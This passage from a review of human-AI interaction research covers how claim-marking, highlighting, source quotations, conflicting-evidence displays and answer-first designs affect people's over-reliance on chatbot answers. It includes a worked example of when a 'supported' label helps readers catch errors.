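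A simpler explanation is that PaperTrail marked claims in the chatbot's replies, while the study measured edits to the drafts, which were not marked. A participant who saw an unsupported claim in a reply learned not to copy it, but still didn't know which sentences in the draft were wrong. Distrust might even reduce editing, because the chatbot was the quickest source of new material.

The sample was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Reliance varied widely between people, and the margin of error is roughly 10 points either way, assuming each person edited their two drafts to a moderately similar extent. The average may also hide opposite reactions, with PaperTrail reassuring some people and alarming others. With ordinary citations, people who trusted the model more edited less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail there was almost no relationship (0.06).

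Making few edits doesn't always mean a participant over-relied on the draft, since the best edit may be to correct a single wrong number. One participant changed nothing but questioned the chatbot to check its accuracy, and would get the same score as someone who left the draft unchanged without reading it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess the quality of the edits. They also dropped 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who had rushed through without using the tools, so the results describe the more engaged participants.

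A better test would be to plant known errors in the drafts and mark the drafts' own claims. Researchers could then count how many errors people fixed and how many correct statements they made incorrect.

#### Choosing which claims to check

In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the marks did apply to the text that people were checking. Eighteen students each prepared two AI-written articles for a teammate and could check only five statements in each. In one article, every sentence was labelled as having low, medium or high support. For the other, U-Lens ranked the most doubtful claims, explained how each might be wrong and suggested a way to check it.

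| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on correct statements | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The difference in correct judgements was not significant, but it understates the benefit of U-Lens because people judged different statements with U-Lens than with the labels. Nearly every statement they checked with U-Lens contained a real error. The averages imply that people correctly identified about 3.5 errors per article with U-Lens, compared with at most 3.1, and probably fewer, with the labels. They also imply that people failed to confirm about a quarter of the errors they checked with U-Lens.

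The list also drew attention away from everything else. One participant admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully, and others worried about losing track of what the article was saying. Anyone using such a tool in practice would need to know how many errors it leaves unmarked.

Highlighting can also connect a claim to its evidence. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), models marked the facts in a question and used matching colours wherever the answer drew on them. This cut the average time people needed to check an answer from 62 to 47 seconds. It helped them recognise right answers, but made them more likely to accept wrong ones. Readers may assume the reasoning is sound because the colours show that the answer uses facts from the question.

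In a study of 104 people, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do and Weisz, 2024) found that participants preferred answers with phrases coloured by how factual they were, and trusted these answers more than unmarked ones. As with the matching colours, that preference doesn't show that people catch more mistakes.

#### Putting the evidence beside the claim

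Quoting the source next to the claim saves readers from looking for it, and people do read evidence that is this easy to reach. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that 64% of participants in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues opened both passages for every claim.

But quotations also involve a trade-off. In CSIRO's experiment, *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people who saw three passages worked faster and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who had the full article, but they also rejected more correct answers.

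### What a "supported" mark must achieve

A mark that reads "supported" tells people where they can stop checking. Whether it helps depends on how many wrong claims receive it.

In an invented example, 10 of 100 claims are wrong, and readers who see no labels miss 60% of the errors. When the claims are labelled "supported" or "unsupported", readers miss 90% of the errors labelled "supported", because they hardly look at claims with that label, but only 10% of the errors labelled "unsupported".

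| | Errors marked "supported" | Errors marked "unsupported" | Errors readers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | – | – | 6.0 |
| Checker catches 8 of 10 errors | 2 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Checker catches 2 of 10 errors | 8 | 2 | 7.4 |

Readers miss more errors with the second checker than with no checker at all. If *s* is the share of errors that it marks as supported, readers miss 90% × *s* + 10% × (1 − *s*) of the errors. This is below 60%, the share they miss without a checker, only if *s* is below 62.5%, so the checker has to catch more than 37.5% of the errors to help.

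The checker has to catch errors in the answers that people see, and it may be worst at catching these, because a passage that misled the model that wrote the answer may also mislead the checker. The risk is probably greater when the same model does both jobs, as in PaperTrail, where Gemini wrote the answers and matched the claims. A checker with 95% accuracy on a mixed set of claims could still miss most of these errors, since it can score well by recognising the many correct claims.

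A checker that only compares an answer with its source can't catch errors that the two share. GPT-5.6 Luna's outdated answer about the head of PayPal agreed with the article it cited, so a "supported" mark would have been accurate even though the answer was wrong. Scores based on similarity can also be high when an answer contradicts its source, because "the drug raises blood pressure" and "the drug does not raise blood pressure" are about the same thing and share most of their words.

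In an earlier CSIRO experiment, people accepted most of the wrong answers when a supposed checker had argued for them. In another earlier experiment, by Law and colleagues, accurate red marks led chatbot users to firmly reject wrong statements.

False alarms matter too. If the better checker in the example also flags 5% of the 90 right claims, readers see 12.5 flags on average, more than a third of them mistaken. Readers who delete every flagged claim would remove 4.5 correct claims along with 8 errors. A flag is more useful if it shows the passage it is based on, so that readers can overrule it.

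### Weighing conflicting evidence

An interface can also show users that the evidence conflicts and let them decide. Si and colleagues did this in an experiment with two-sided arguments generated by a single model. Real conflict between sources should give users a better reason for doubt than such arguments do, but the closest recent experiments use conflicting AI outputs or reviews.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people saw advice from an AI that combined several assessments, one of them based on images. Showing that the assessments agreed made people follow the advice more, but showing disagreement didn't change their decisions. People tended to override wrong advice more often when the assessments disagreed, even if the interface hid the disagreement, probably because they noticed for themselves that these cases were difficult.

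*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave people predictions from panels of AI advisers. When all three advisers on a panel agreed on the right answer, people who had started out wrong switched to it more often. When the advisers disagreed, people could tell that at least one was wrong, but not which one. They relied less on the majority, but their decisions didn't necessarily become more accurate.

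People seem to want more information when they see a conflict. *First Impressions* (2026) paired AI summaries with user reviews. When the two agreed, 89.3% of participants felt they had enough information, compared with 80.6% when they conflicted. Wanting more information in that case is sensible, but most participants were still satisfied, and those who want more may not find it.

Showing several sources could increase over-reliance if users gain more trust when sources agree than they lose when sources conflict. Three websites that copied the same false press release would look like three confirmations. An interface that counts agreeing sources should therefore show whether they are independent. When sources conflict, it could show details that might explain why, such as the date of each source or the group of patients it covers.

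### Answering before seeing the answer

People who commit to an answer before seeing the system's can compare the two. Yuning Yao's master's thesis at Leiden University describes a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept advice. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people liked those interfaces less. *Justified or Just Convincing?* concludes from the research on such measures that they reduce over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance.

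Answering before seeing the advice isn't enough by itself. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered first, and people given plain advice still followed 56% of the wrong advice on the logic questions. Some of that did no harm, because only 36% of first answers were right and people were often replacing one wrong answer with another. Answering first protects people only if they know enough to get the answer right.

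Yao (2026), in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, also had all participants judge short news items before seeing an AI's verdict. Their final answers agreed with wrong verdicts about 61% of the time, with or without highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. Revealing the highlights one at a time and adding a cautionary cue lowered agreement with wrong verdicts, and possibly with right ones too, but the statistical evidence for these differences was weak.

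Everyone in both studies answered first, so neither study can show what difference answering first made. A test of this would ask only a random half of participants to answer first, give everyone the same answers and sources, and count the time spent on the first attempt. On the logic questions, people spent longer on their first attempt than on reading the advice and answering again.

A search assistant can encourage independent judgement more gently. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) compared such an assistant with ordinary links and an AI overview on health questions. Wrong overviews lowered people's accuracy, but the assistant didn't produce all the expected benefits. People visited few pages, probably because the questions had yes-or-no answers that often appeared in the search snippets.
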